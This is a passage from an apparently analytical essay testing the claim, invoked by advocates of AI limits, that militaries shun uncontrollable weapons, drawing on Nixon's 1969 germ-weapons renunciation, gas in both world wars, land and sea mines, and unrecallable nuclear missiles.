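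Of the five, only DuBridge, a physicist, made control his chief concern. Kissinger's briefing memorandum listed it as one of several reasons. Wheeler, the only officer in the table, did not mention it when he spoke about biological weapons.

Wheeler did not fight very hard, however. After DuBridge spoke, he told Nixon that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like at least a small defensive research programme. The entire biological stock came to pounds rather than tons. At the October meeting, Kissinger had described the military's low interest in biological weapons as tacit arms control. The commanders may have had so little use for a slow weapon of uncertain effect that they were willing to lose it, even though their representatives defended it. This is the best support for the control argument in the minutes, but it amounts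 to indifference rather than refusal, and the weapons' poor performance would explain that indifference just as well.

Laird wanted to protect chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He complained that opponents of biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, so he wanted the government to treat the two separately. Nixon did so on 25 November. His order dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare", renounced every form of biological warfare, limited biological research to defence, and asked for plans to dispose of the biological stocks. It kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It also extended the American promise not to use lethal chemicals first to incapacitating ones, but excluded tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

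### Whether the stated reason was true

Tucker and Regis both doubt that Nixon gave his real reason. In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker calls the claims about uncontrollable weapons and global epidemics "demonstrably false". He argues that extensive field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather. He adds that the stockpiled agents could not have set off secondary epidemics because none was contagious between people.

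The trials he has in mind were large. In a 1964 series called Shady Grove, a Skyhawk attack aircraft released clouds of infectious bacteria over the Pacific on 20 nights. Five tugboats carrying caged monkeys lay in a line up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long stayed infectious for more than 60 miles.

This is good evidence that users could foresee roughly where a cloud would go, but foresight is only one of the four abilities that make up control. Nobody could call the cloud back, and an agent that remains infectious for 60 miles is very difficult to keep away from a neighbouring town, or from one's own troops if the wind changes. The trials also took place in a steady breeze over open ocean, where prediction is easiest. Tucker is right about the epidemic that Nixon described, but the trials are consistent with a narrower complaint, that users could not confine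 the weapons. The footnote in the options paper, with its large safety zones, supports that complaint.

Nixon's decision on toxins is stronger evidence against the stated reason. Toxins do not reproduce, so they cannot start an epidemic, but he renounced them anyway in February 1970. According to a memorandum from the previous December, described by Wampler, the stock consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin, and the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitant worth further research. Nixon kept nerve gas, which also drifts with the wind. If controllability had been the deciding factor, he would have had more reason to give up nerve gas than botulinum cartridges.

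Tucker suggests other motives. By giving up biological weapons, Nixon could deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. The 1969 minutes support this, as they record Laird saying almost exactly the same thing. Tucker also finds it plausible that American planners feared poor countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap answer to nuclear ones, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons were useless. Officials knew the premise of that argument, since everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire a biological capability before a nuclear one. But neither meeting's record shows anyone proposing to mislead other governments, so this motive is more speculative.

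Whatever Nixon's real reasons for renouncing germ weapons, the belief that they were uncontrollable helped him, even where it was exaggerated, because it gave him a simple public explanation that cast no doubt on chemical or nuclear weapons. Advocates of AI limits who cite his 1969 statement are citing that public explanation. The people who had made this argument in private were mainly scientists, and they prevailed because the defense secretary and the president had other reasons to agree with them.

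### Evidence of real danger to the user

The science advisers also feared that microbes released in large numbers might mutate, or might settle in local animals and go on infecting people long after a war. This was a better argument than the one about global plagues, and Tucker's point about contagion between people doesn't rebut it. Mosquitoes carry the Venezuelan encephalitis virus between horses and people, and tularemia circulates among rodents, rabbits and ticks. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades. The British government tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, in 1942 and 1943, and did not declare it safe until 1990.

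These dangers would fall mostly on whoever lived in the area afterwards. A commander striking a distant enemy city he never planned to enter might ignore them, but one planning to advance through the target area could not. The best-known report of a biological weapon harming the side that used it concerns an army that advanced in this way.

Japan's Unit 731, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii, made germ weapons in occupied Manchuria and tested them on prisoners and villagers. In 1940 its aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns, causing outbreaks. According to Tucker's review, Ishii wanted to make the effects of disease more predictable and controllable. During a 1942 campaign in Zhejiang province, his men spread cholera, plague and other diseases in areas the army was about to leave. Japanese troops reportedly then entered some of those areas. The usual figures are more than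 10,000 Japanese soldiers infected and more than 1,700 dead, mostly from cholera.

The evidence for those numbers is thin. The historian Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994) takes them from an American interrogation of a captured Japanese soldier, who said he had seen the death toll in records at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the true total was higher. He was well placed to know, but he was one man recalling a document that has not surfaced. Cholera and dysentery were also common among soldiers in wartime China, so no one could tell even from accurate hospital figures how many men Japan's own weapons had infected. It is reasonable to believe that Japanese troops suffered serious blowback in 1942, but not to treat 1,700 as a measured number.

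Accidental losses on this scale, if they happened as reported, did not make the Japanese army give up biological weapons. Unit 731 carried on until the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in August 1945. At most, its commanders may have become more careful about where they released germs.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union is the strongest counterexample to the idea that uncontrollable weapons repel armed forces. Its programme began in 1928 and, according to Tucker's review, later became far larger than any other. American officials knew little about it in 1969. In an estimate that Mauroni reprints, intelligence analysts judged that the Soviets could make and stockpile biological agents in militarily significant quantities, but they had too little evidence to say which agents or how much. At the October meeting, the official speaking for the Central Intelligence Agency knew of Soviet and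 Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Officials set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the offensive programme had continued throughout the Cold War.

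Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviets had prepared smallpox and plague for use in war. Alibek is a defector, and outsiders cannot fully check his account. If he is right, the Soviets chose agents of a kind the American stockpile left out, which spread between people and which nobody could expect to confine. Distance made up for some of this lack of control. Regis argues, as Tucker reports, that the fear of a biological weapon returning to its user carries little weight when bombers or missiles deliver it thousands of miles away.

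In 1979 the programme killed more than 60 Soviet citizens when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air. Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, later led an investigation which found that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Livestock died farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. The pattern supports Tucker's argument that a cloud of spores behaves predictably, though this did not protect the people in its path. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat and continued the programme.

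Secrecy makes it hard to know what Soviet officers thought. Few of them would have known enough to object, and any who did object had no independent legislature or press to appeal to. American intelligence believed in 1969 that Soviet doctrine reserved chemical and biological weapons for retaliation in a general nuclear war. That would be consistent with generals not wanting to use germs in an ordinary campaign, but it contradicts the stronger claim that forces will refuse to build, store or plan for weapons they cannot control.

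### Gas

Armies have used gas on a large scale, so its history is better evidence of what commanders do once a weapon has hurt their own side. The British Army first used it at the Battle of Loos in northern France on 25 September 1915, five months after a German gas attack at Ypres. General Douglas Haig was short of artillery shells and counted on about 140 tons of chlorine, released from cylinders, to make up for the shortage. Before dawn the air was almost still. Haig had an aide light a cigarette to see which way the smoke drifted, and gave the order. He then asked whether there was still time to stop, but one of his corps commanders replied that there was not.

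On part of the front the wind was wrong for releasing gas. An officer in charge of the cylinders there was unwilling to open them, but his divisional commander ordered him to go ahead. In some places the chlorine hung over the British trenches or blew back into them. The usual figure for British gas casualties is 2,632, of whom seven died. In the battle as a whole, the British had more than 50,000 killed, wounded and missing.

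At Loos, an officer on the spot saw that he could not control the gas and objected, as proponents of the control argument would expect, but his superior overruled him because the attack depended on it. After the accident, the British kept releasing chlorine and phosgene from cylinders and looked for ways to get the gas farther from their own men. Gas shells helped, as did the Livens projector, a simple mortar that from 1917 threw drums of gas into the enemy's lines. By 1918 both sides were using more gas than in any earlier year. Officers treated lack of control as a technical fault to fix while they kept using the weapon.

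By 1939 armies could deliver gas with shells, bombs and aircraft spray, much more accurately than Haig could. Britain, Germany and later the United States held large stocks, and Germany had secretly discovered nerve agents. Yet none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe. The control argument does not easily explain this timing, since armies had used gas freely when it was hardest to control and abstained once it had become easier.

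Frederic Brown, an American army officer, argues in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that armed forces never absorbed gas into their plans. Few professional officers wanted it. It required special training, clothing and supplies, and it slowed down any army that advanced through it. Because nobody had prepared properly, using gas first never looked worthwhile when the chance came. In his account, officers were an important source of restraint, but they objected to gas because it was a nuisance rather than because they couldn't control it.

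The 1969 options paper lends this some support. It argued that replying to gas with gas would force an enemy to work under the same cumbersome conditions as American troops, with protective clothing, restricted movement and limited supplies. On this account, the main effect of gas was to make fighting harder for everyone.

In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares gas with the bombing of cities and the sinking of merchant ships without warning, which governments also hoped to avoid in the Second World War. He argues that organisational culture, meaning a force's settled beliefs about how to fight, is a better explanation of which limits held than legal rules or calculations of advantage. Forces built around submarines or bombers pushed for wider use of them, but few officers pushed for gas because no major army in Europe had built its way of fighting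 around it.

In Britain, however, the army's resistance to using gas did not last once the country's survival seemed to be at stake. In June 1940, with a German invasion expected, General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on the beaches even if the Germans had not used gas first. A senior colleague objected that this would betray British principles and bring retaliation on a crowded island, and Dill dropped the idea. Churchill then took it up, and the army prepared to use the gas. The officers' objections were about honour and retaliation, although gas on a beach can easily drift inland over the defenders. In 1944, Churchill wanted to consider gas attacks on Germany, but his military planners advised against them because retaliation would hurt the Allied armies in France and civilians in Britain.

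Richard Price puts more weight on a taboo. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) he notes that governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 to ban shells filled with asphyxiating gas, before anyone had a useful one. The ban failed in the First World War, but it had marked gas as a separate and shameful category, so politicians kept the decision to use it for themselves. Tucker similarly traces the taboo on germ weapons to an old human aversion to poison and disease. Such a taboo does not depend on whether a weapon is controllable, so it would have covered the accurate gas bombs of 1940 as well as the cylinders at Loos.

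American officials in 1969 preferred the simplest explanation, fear of retaliation. Laird said that armed forces in this century had used lethal gas only when their opponents had no immediate way to reply, citing early World War I, Ethiopia and Yemen. Wheeler told Nixon much the same. The claim also fits Japan's use of gas against China, but it fits the later years of World War I less well, when armies with plenty of gas used it on each other every week. Both men were arguing for keeping an American stockpile, so they had a motive to credit deterrence. Brown's and Legro's explanations help explain the later years of World War I, since the armies of 1918 had made gas part of their routines and those of 1939 had not.

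## Land mines and sea mines

Almost every modern army has used mines, although no common weapon gives its user less control over whom it hits. A mine is an explosive device that usually goes off when a person, vehicle or ship touches it or comes close. Unlike a rifleman, who sees a target before firing, a soldier who lays a mine commits to using force before any target has appeared, and he may be miles away by the time one does.

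A commander who lays a land mine chooses where it goes and can foresee exactly what it will do, but he can't choose or foresee whether an enemy, a farmer or a friendly soldier will set it off. Unless the mine has a timer, he also can't limit how long it stays dangerous. Recalling it means digging it up, which can be fatal.

Armies accept limited control over mines because a minefield lets them guard ground with few soldiers. It can protect a flank, slow an attack or push the attackers towards the defender's guns. But it also blocks the defender's own troops. The defender has to record where the mines are, warn every unit that may pass that way, and stop the enemy from digging them up. If commanders put control above everything else, they would have given up mines long ago. Most kept them and looked for mines that stop working after a while.

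### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

Governments put the idea of a mine that disarms itself into law in 1907, after sea mines had harmed their users and neutrals as well as the enemy in the Russo-Japanese War. In February 1904, at the start of the war, the Russian minelayer Yenisei struck one of its own mines near Port Arthur and sank. The cruiser Boyarin hit another soon afterwards. Other mines broke loose and drifted along the coast of neutral China. The Chinese delegation told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people.

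The conference agreed on a convention about automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. A plug that dissolves in seawater and lets the mine flood, for example, could meet the one-hour limit. Because this limit is built into the mine, a captain cannot choose to keep it live for a week.

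The one-hour rule did little to constrain navies. An unanchored mine was most useful to a fleeing ship, whose crew could drop it in front of a pursuer, and it would have served that purpose well before the hour was up. Britain, which had the world's largest merchant fleet, had wanted to ban such mines altogether.

The convention is vaguer where a firm limit would have hampered navies more. States that lay anchored minefields promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless after a limited time, and to announce the danger zones when military needs permit. The convention also applies only if every state fighting in a war has joined it, and Russia never signed. During the First World War, thousands of mines washed ashore in the neutral Netherlands, some still live.

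### The minefield at Phuoc Tuy

Land mines can also fall into enemy hands. In 1967 Brigadier Stuart Graham commanded the Australian task force in Phuoc Tuy province, in southern Vietnam. He had too few soldiers to keep enemy units away from the villages by patrolling, so he ordered a fenced minefield 11 kilometres long. His engineers filled it with more than 20,000 American M16 mines. An M16 jumps to between knee and waist height before it explodes, and usually kills anyone within 25 metres.

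*The Minefield* (Lockhart, 2007) reports that about half the mines the Australians laid in May 1967 sat on a grenade that was supposed to explode if anyone lifted them. Graham's subordinates warned him that this would not stop a determined enemy, but he went ahead. Some 30 guerrillas of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting the South Vietnamese government, died trying to lift mines. Then one survived because a detonator was damp, and the guerrillas studied the device and trained villagers to deal with it. They were lifting mines by the end of May. By September they had as many as 2,000 and planted them in the path of Australian patrols.

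Lockhart conservatively estimates that these mines killed 55 soldiers of the task force and wounded about 250 between May 1967 and November 1971. That was about 10% of all Australian casualties in the war, but M16 mines caused more than half of the task force's casualties from May 1969 to May 1970. On 21 July 1969 a lieutenant stepped on one, and that mine and a second one nearby killed two men and wounded 23. Lockhart also counted 42 allied soldiers and civilians killed and 172 injured, most of them Vietnamese, as cited in Stephens's *What wars do to soldiers*.

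In *The Minefield*, a review of Lockhart's book, the retired Australian brigadier Buring says he thinks Lockhart blames the minefield for too much. He points out that other minefields in the area held nearly as many M16 mines, so the guerrillas had another supply. The official history of the Australian engineers also holds that mine casualties would have been high without the minefield. Buring is baffled that nobody guarded it. Australian patrols were supposed to watch the eastern side and South Vietnamese forces the western side, yet people lifted mines unchallenged.

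Even with Buring's corrections, this is among the clearest cases of a force arming its enemy. It supports the control argument's premise that commanders have good reason to avoid weapons they can't control. But the officer used one anyway because he was short of men, as Haig had done at Loos when he was short of shells.

### Mines in the 1991 Gulf War

American forces took more than 2.2 million land mines to the 1991 Gulf War and reported using about 118,000, according to *Military Operations* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates the US government for Congress. All the mines they reported using were designed to destroy themselves after a set time. They had brought more than 200,000 older antipersonnel mines, which stay live for years, and reported using none of them.

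Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps aircraft dropped 116,770 of the mines in Gator cluster bombs. The targets included an Iraqi-held airfield and places where mobile missile launchers might be hidden. Marine artillery fired another 864. The Army, which had most of the soldiers on the ground, reported no confirmed use, though it was unsure about two minefields.

Some commanders did not want mines anywhere their own side might have to cross. A report by the services on the lessons of the war found them "afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because of the danger of fratricide, and partly blamed poor training. Before the war the Army had restricted live training with its older antipersonnel mines because they were too dangerous. One officer told GAO that M16 mines had caused 10 casualties in his unit during practice in Germany in 1990.

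This is good evidence that commanders will leave a weapon unused because they distrust it, but weaker evidence that distrust was the only reason. A force planning a fast advance had little use for barriers, and a senior commander said that nobody had forbidden mines and that officers chose whatever suited the mission. No service could identify a single Iraqi loss that American mines had caused.

The aircrews who dropped the mines would not have to walk through them. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves in the minefields. On 28 February 1991 an Army corps warned its soldiers, in a message that Human Rights Watch later published, that the allies had advanced so quickly that they might meet live Gator mines, whose timers had not yet run out.

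The audit lists 1,364 American casualties, of whom 385 died. Exploding mines and leftover munitions caused 177 of these, as follows.

| Cause | Killed or injured |
|---|---|
| Iraqi mines | 35 |
| Mines that nobody identified | 46 |
| American cluster bomblets that had failed to explode on impact | 80 |
| Other unexploded munitions of unknown type | 16 |

Mines caused 81 casualties (6% of the total), including 12 deaths. The services attributed none of the 81 to American mines, but the origin of the mines in 46 cases is unknown. Human Rights Watch had earlier given a figure of 34%, which may count only some kinds of casualty. The audit uses fuller service records, but these sometimes list the same explosion as both a mine and a bomblet.

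American bomblets did as much recorded harm to American troops as all the mines combined. So many failed to explode that they formed accidental minefields. The 1st Cavalry Division found 20 miles of its supply route covered with them, and disposal teams took about five days to clear two lanes. Some commanders hesitated to use such weapons after that. But for batches of artillery bomblets that failed more than 40% of the time, an Army test document listed firing more of them as one way to make up for the failures. That would restore the effect on the enemy but leave even more duds for friendly troops to cross.

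### How the timers work, and how often they fail

A self-destructing mine goes through several steps, which an Army field manual sets out:

1. It receives two arming signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic and starts the clock.
2. A delay lets the mine come to rest and the aircraft or vehicle get away.
3. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% fail and blow up at once.
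4. The others stay active until something triggers them or their time runs out. They start to blow up at 80% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

If self-destruction fails, the battery runs down within 120 days and the mine can no longer fire. Engineers call this backup self-deactivation.

The usual self-destruct settings for scatterable mines are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. Wright's *Scatterable Munitions-Unexploded Ordnance (UXO)= Fratricide* (1993), an Army War College paper, explains that crews choose the setting for Gator mines when they load the dispenser onto the aircraft, while the factory fixes it for artillery mines. The commander sets the limit, but only from a short list. After release, nobody can shorten the time to let friendly troops through or extend it to hold off an attack. The timer limits harm without recognising targets, as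 do the time and area limits that military rules place on autonomous weapons.

A timer that disables mines after a set period gives commanders back some of the mobility that mines take away. It also protects farmers who return months later, but not civilians who are there in the first hours. A group of retired officers convened by the Red Cross in 1996 expected that a large air-dropped minefield would cause far more civilian casualties than a conventional one, because villagers, unlike trained troops, could not cope with unmarked mines.

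Claims about how often the timers fail differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Basis | Failure rate | Number for 118,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, from proving-ground tests | 0.01% fail to self-destruct | About 12 |
| Wright | 1 in 1,000 live after the set time | About 118 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct | About 2,400 to 5,900 |
| Clearance contractor in Kuwait | At least 1.7%, if its count is right | 1,977 found in one of seven sectors |

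The Defense Department's figure comes from tests of almost 67,000 mines, which left none live, so the true failure rate on a proving ground is very probably below about 1 in 22,000. But on battlefields, sand, snow and slopes make self-destruction less reliable, and between 5% and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. In an Army study from 2000, the artillery-fired antitank mine had dud rates of over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones.

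Some of the gap comes from counting different things. A mine that fails to blow up may be harmless because it never armed or its battery has died. In one test of 564 mines from the Volcano, a dispenser that scatters them from a vehicle, 66 failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. But a soldier who finds an unexploded mine can't tell which kind it is, so he has to treat it as live. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, the longest timer setting plus a safety margin of about half that time.

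In a written reply to a draft of the audit, the Department of Defense (2002) objected strongly, complaining of "assertions and speculations" without factual support. It argued that there was no evidence American mines had caused any of the unexplained casualties, and that other munitions might equally have caused some of those blamed on mines. It accused the auditors of confusing mines with unexploded bomblets and of judging mines by one war. Its best point was that the contractor reported finding 746 artillery-fired antitank mines, although American forces had fired only 432.

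That discrepancy is serious, and neither side resolved it. But the department offered no count of its own, and it had used the contractor's data in a report to Congress in 2000. Its manager for mine programmes had visited the clearance in 1992 and thought the work thorough. The records of use were also unreliable. Wright had written in 1993 that American forces fired no artillery mines, but the services later reported 864. The contractor's sector also included the airfield that American aircraft had mined heavily, so multiplying its count by seven would exaggerate the total. The strongest evidence against the 0.01% figure remains the Army's own manual, which implies thousands of failures, as the contractor's count does.

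### Officers for and against a ban

American officers have disagreed about mines for decades. *In Its Own Words* (1997), by Human Rights Watch and a veterans' foundation, quotes a Marine captain who wrote in 1954 that the people who knew mines best hated them, partly because they struck "friend and foe alike". General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, said in 1993 that American mines had killed more Americans than enemies.

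In April 1996 fifteen retired commanders asked President Bill Clinton to ban all antipersonnel mines. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They argued that other weapons could do the same job, so a ban would not make American forces less effective or less safe. Lieutenant General David Palmer added that an army built around manoeuvre should not obstruct its own movement. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, recalled that many officers had told him privately they would never stake their soldiers' lives on the mines' timers.

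Both organisations were campaigning for a ban, and the foundation paid for the commanders' letter to appear as a newspaper advertisement, so they had reason to quote officers who agreed with them. Serving leaders, however, opposed a bill to stop spending on new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. According to Kozaryn's *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (1997), a Pentagon news story, its opponents included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all the service chiefs and nine commanders of major US commands. So did 24 retired four-star generals, among them another former chairman and six former heads of the Marine Corps. They cited studies suggesting that American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35% without self-destructing mines.

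The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that self-destructing mines reduced the risk to American soldiers, and that commanders needed "maximum flexibility" until a replacement existed. William Cohen, the secretary of defense, had argued two weeks earlier that such mines left no permanent hazard. The chiefs accepted President Clinton's order to give up mines without timers everywhere except Korea, and by July 1997 the Defense Department had destroyed 1.1 million of them. Controllability clearly influenced which mines the Pentagon fought to keep. But Clinton had ordered it to give up the others, and the exception was Korea, where it most feared an invasion. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who pointed to a million soldiers facing each other across the Korean border.

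In September 1997 President Clinton refused to sign the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* reports that he told the Pentagon to find alternatives to self-destructing mines by 2003, or by 2006 in Korea. In 2002 the American stockpile still held about 18 million mines, including 2.9 million without timers.

### Mines since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC (2025), the campaign against mines and cluster bombs, counted 166 countries bound by it on 1 December 2025. Five of them were already leaving. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, which started a six-month wait. No country had left before. Global Issues' *Landmine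 casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that their reason was the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, with production possibly starting at the end of 2026, according to the campaign's 2026 report as summarised by Common Dreams (2026), an American progressive news site. That is nearly as many mines as the United States had in its entire stockpile in 2002, including antitank mines. Finland is also preparing to bring back antipersonnel mines. It did not join the treaty until 2012, largely because its defence planners relied on mines to hold a long border with few troops. A shortage of troops also led Graham to build his barrier.

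These states gave up mines by treaty, so their return to the weapon is evidence of how well a legal restraint holds under threat. It also suggests that their commanders do not dislike mines enough to refuse them without a treaty. Governments that expect to defend their own land are paying for mines in large numbers, although their own soldiers and citizens would have to live with them.

Ukraine has gone further while still a party to the treaty, asking the United States for antipersonnel mines and receiving them in November and December 2024 despite an American export moratorium dating from 1992. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) cites public information suggesting that Ukraine is also making mines, some for drones to place. Ukraine says it can suspend parts of the treaty during a war, which the campaign's researchers dispute. Ukraine is still investigating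 reports that its forces used mines around Izium in 2022, when Russia held the city.

Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has modified commercial drones to scatter antipersonnel mines in and around Kherson. Human Rights Watch reports that these mines have killed dozens of civilians and injured hundreds. The drone gives the user much more control over where a mine lands, but the victim still sets it off.

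American policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with the party in power. President Barack Obama limited their use to the defence of South Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and Trump's second administration lifted it again in 2025. Commanders' need for control can't have changed four times in 11 years, so civilian orders explain these changes better.

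The campaign's 2026 report says American forces "may have used" antivehicle mines from the Gator system in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. Independent researchers reached that view by examining images and working out where they were taken, which is weaker evidence than an official admission. The United States has not joined the treaty, which does not cover antivehicle mines. If the finding is right, American forces have again dropped mines from the air using the system whose unrecorded minefields endangered their own troops in 1991.

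In May 2026 the US Army tested laying mines without a crew. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that soldiers in Michigan fired a truck-mounted Volcano by remote control, and that it then laid two minefields without human assistance. The Volcano can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. An unmanned truck keeps engineers out of danger in a job that killed or wounded about 13 of them at Phuoc Tuy, and it could log the position of each minefield more reliably than aircrews did in 1991. The mines have timers that run for between 4 hours and 15 days, and until the timers run out, the mines are as dangerous to the Army's own soldiers as to anyone else.

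## Missiles, torpedoes and nuclear weapons accepted without recall

Commanders cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and it then coasts to its target. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union still built their nuclear forces around these missiles, so their most destructive weapons lacked the kind of control that people often assume commanders need most.

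Bombers offered an alternative because, from the late 1950s, American crews launched on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless ordered to attack. American officers doubted the early missiles, but mainly for reasons other than the lack of recall. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* quotes Thomas Power, a future head of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. He said in 1947 that only bombers would carry out long-range attacks for the next ten years. Atomic bombs then weighed five tons, too much for any missile engineers had in mind.

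Another head of the command, Curtis LeMay, expected the first intercontinental missiles to be inaccurate. In a speech summarised in Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), he proposed using them to hold down Soviet air defences until his bombers arrived. As bomber generals, both men had reason to see the missile as an aid to the bomber or a rival to it. By the time the Air Force began deploying these missiles, it wanted a force it could launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019), which left no time to reconsider.

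### Why nobody added a way to stop them

Test missiles carry explosives so that controllers can destroy them in flight. Armed missiles have no such device, although engineers know how to build one. *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure* describes a test on 27 July 2011 in which controllers in California blew up an unarmed Minuteman 3 soon after it malfunctioned.

Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which draws on Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, reports that the Strategic Air Command refused to fit its missiles with a device for destroying them after launch. Its commander, Thomas Power, argued that enemy agents could use the device to "dud" the weapons, and the command feared that the Soviets might use it to blow up every missile in midflight.

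In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to destroy or disarm a nuclear weapon launched by accident. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) found that the United States still had no means of doing this. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials but found no official study of destroying missiles after launch.

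He designed a system in which satellites would detect the launch, an official with authority over nuclear weapons would decide whether to abort it, and other satellites would relay a coded signal to destroy the warhead high above the earth. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion combinations, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. He worried more about stolen codes, so he proposed a separate signal that would permanently switch off the receiver once the president had irrevocably decided on war.

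Frankel concluded that there was no scientific or logical basis for rejecting the idea on security grounds. Power's objection still has some merit, because a spy who stole enough codes could disarm much of the force at once, while no armed missile had ever been launched by accident. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the system mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable.

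Power's reasoning complicates the control argument because he wanted control too, but thought that a weapon nobody could stop was safer from the enemy than one with a way to stop it.

### What replaced recall

Because it could not recall a missile after launch, the Air Force relied on predicting what the missile would do. It regularly takes a Minuteman from its silo, removes the warhead and fires the missile from California towards the Marshall Islands, about 4,200 miles away. When the deputy secretary of defense asked about the reliability of the early models, Wheeler sent him a staff analysis in October 1964 (*MINUTEMAN Missile Reliability*, 1964). But the test launches use only a sample of the missiles, under favourable conditions, and the Air Force has never fired a Minuteman over its full range from an operational silo.

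Fixed targets also made missiles predictable. A ballistic missile flies to coordinates that people chose beforehand and doesn't search for a target. Since a 1994 agreement with Russia, the United States has aimed its missiles at open ocean in peacetime, so one launched by mistake with those settings should fall into the sea. Commanders set this limit and can remove it, since crews can load real targets very quickly.

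The third safeguard was tight control before launch. Two officers in a Minuteman control centre have to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre must also send the command. Frankel notes that the warhead arms itself only in flight, so no signal can detonate it in its silo.

Civilians imposed much of the control above the level of the crews. In July 1948 the armed services asked President Harry Truman to let them hold the atomic bombs themselves. Burr quotes his reply that "this isn't a military weapon", and Truman kept the bombs with a civilian commission, though he later relaxed this rule. President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Civilians controlled targets less tightly than launches. Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan asked for limited attack options, but the military planners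 in Nebraska did not follow this guidance until civilians in the Pentagon gained some influence in the mid-1980s.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always explode when the president orders it and never explode otherwise. Feaver, whose theory of delegation was described earlier, made this "always/never" problem the centre of his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The problem is hard because a measure that makes an unwanted explosion less likely can also make a wanted one less certain.

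Engineers keep an accident from setting off a nuclear bomb by placing open switches in its firing circuit. American designers aim for less than one chance in a million that an accident will cause a nuclear explosion. A good switch reduces the chance to about one in a thousand, so they use two independent ones (0.001 × 0.001). But both must close for the bomb to work when ordered. Suppose each closes 99.5% of the time. Of every 1,000 bombs, about five would fail with one switch and about ten with two.

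Engineers also have to decide when the switches should close. Stevens (2001), a Sandia engineer, explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that a safety switch should close as late as possible, while a lock against unauthorised use should open as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the crew is ready. Sandia, which designs much of the non-nuclear equipment in American weapons, therefore kept the two devices separate.

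Stevens describes a case in which the Air Force put readiness ahead of safety. The B61-5 bomb was the first with an improved safety system, which needed a special electrical signal before the bomb would arm. The ageing F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch that required the signal. The bombs then stood on alert with one of their two safety devices disabled.

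### Locks on the bomb

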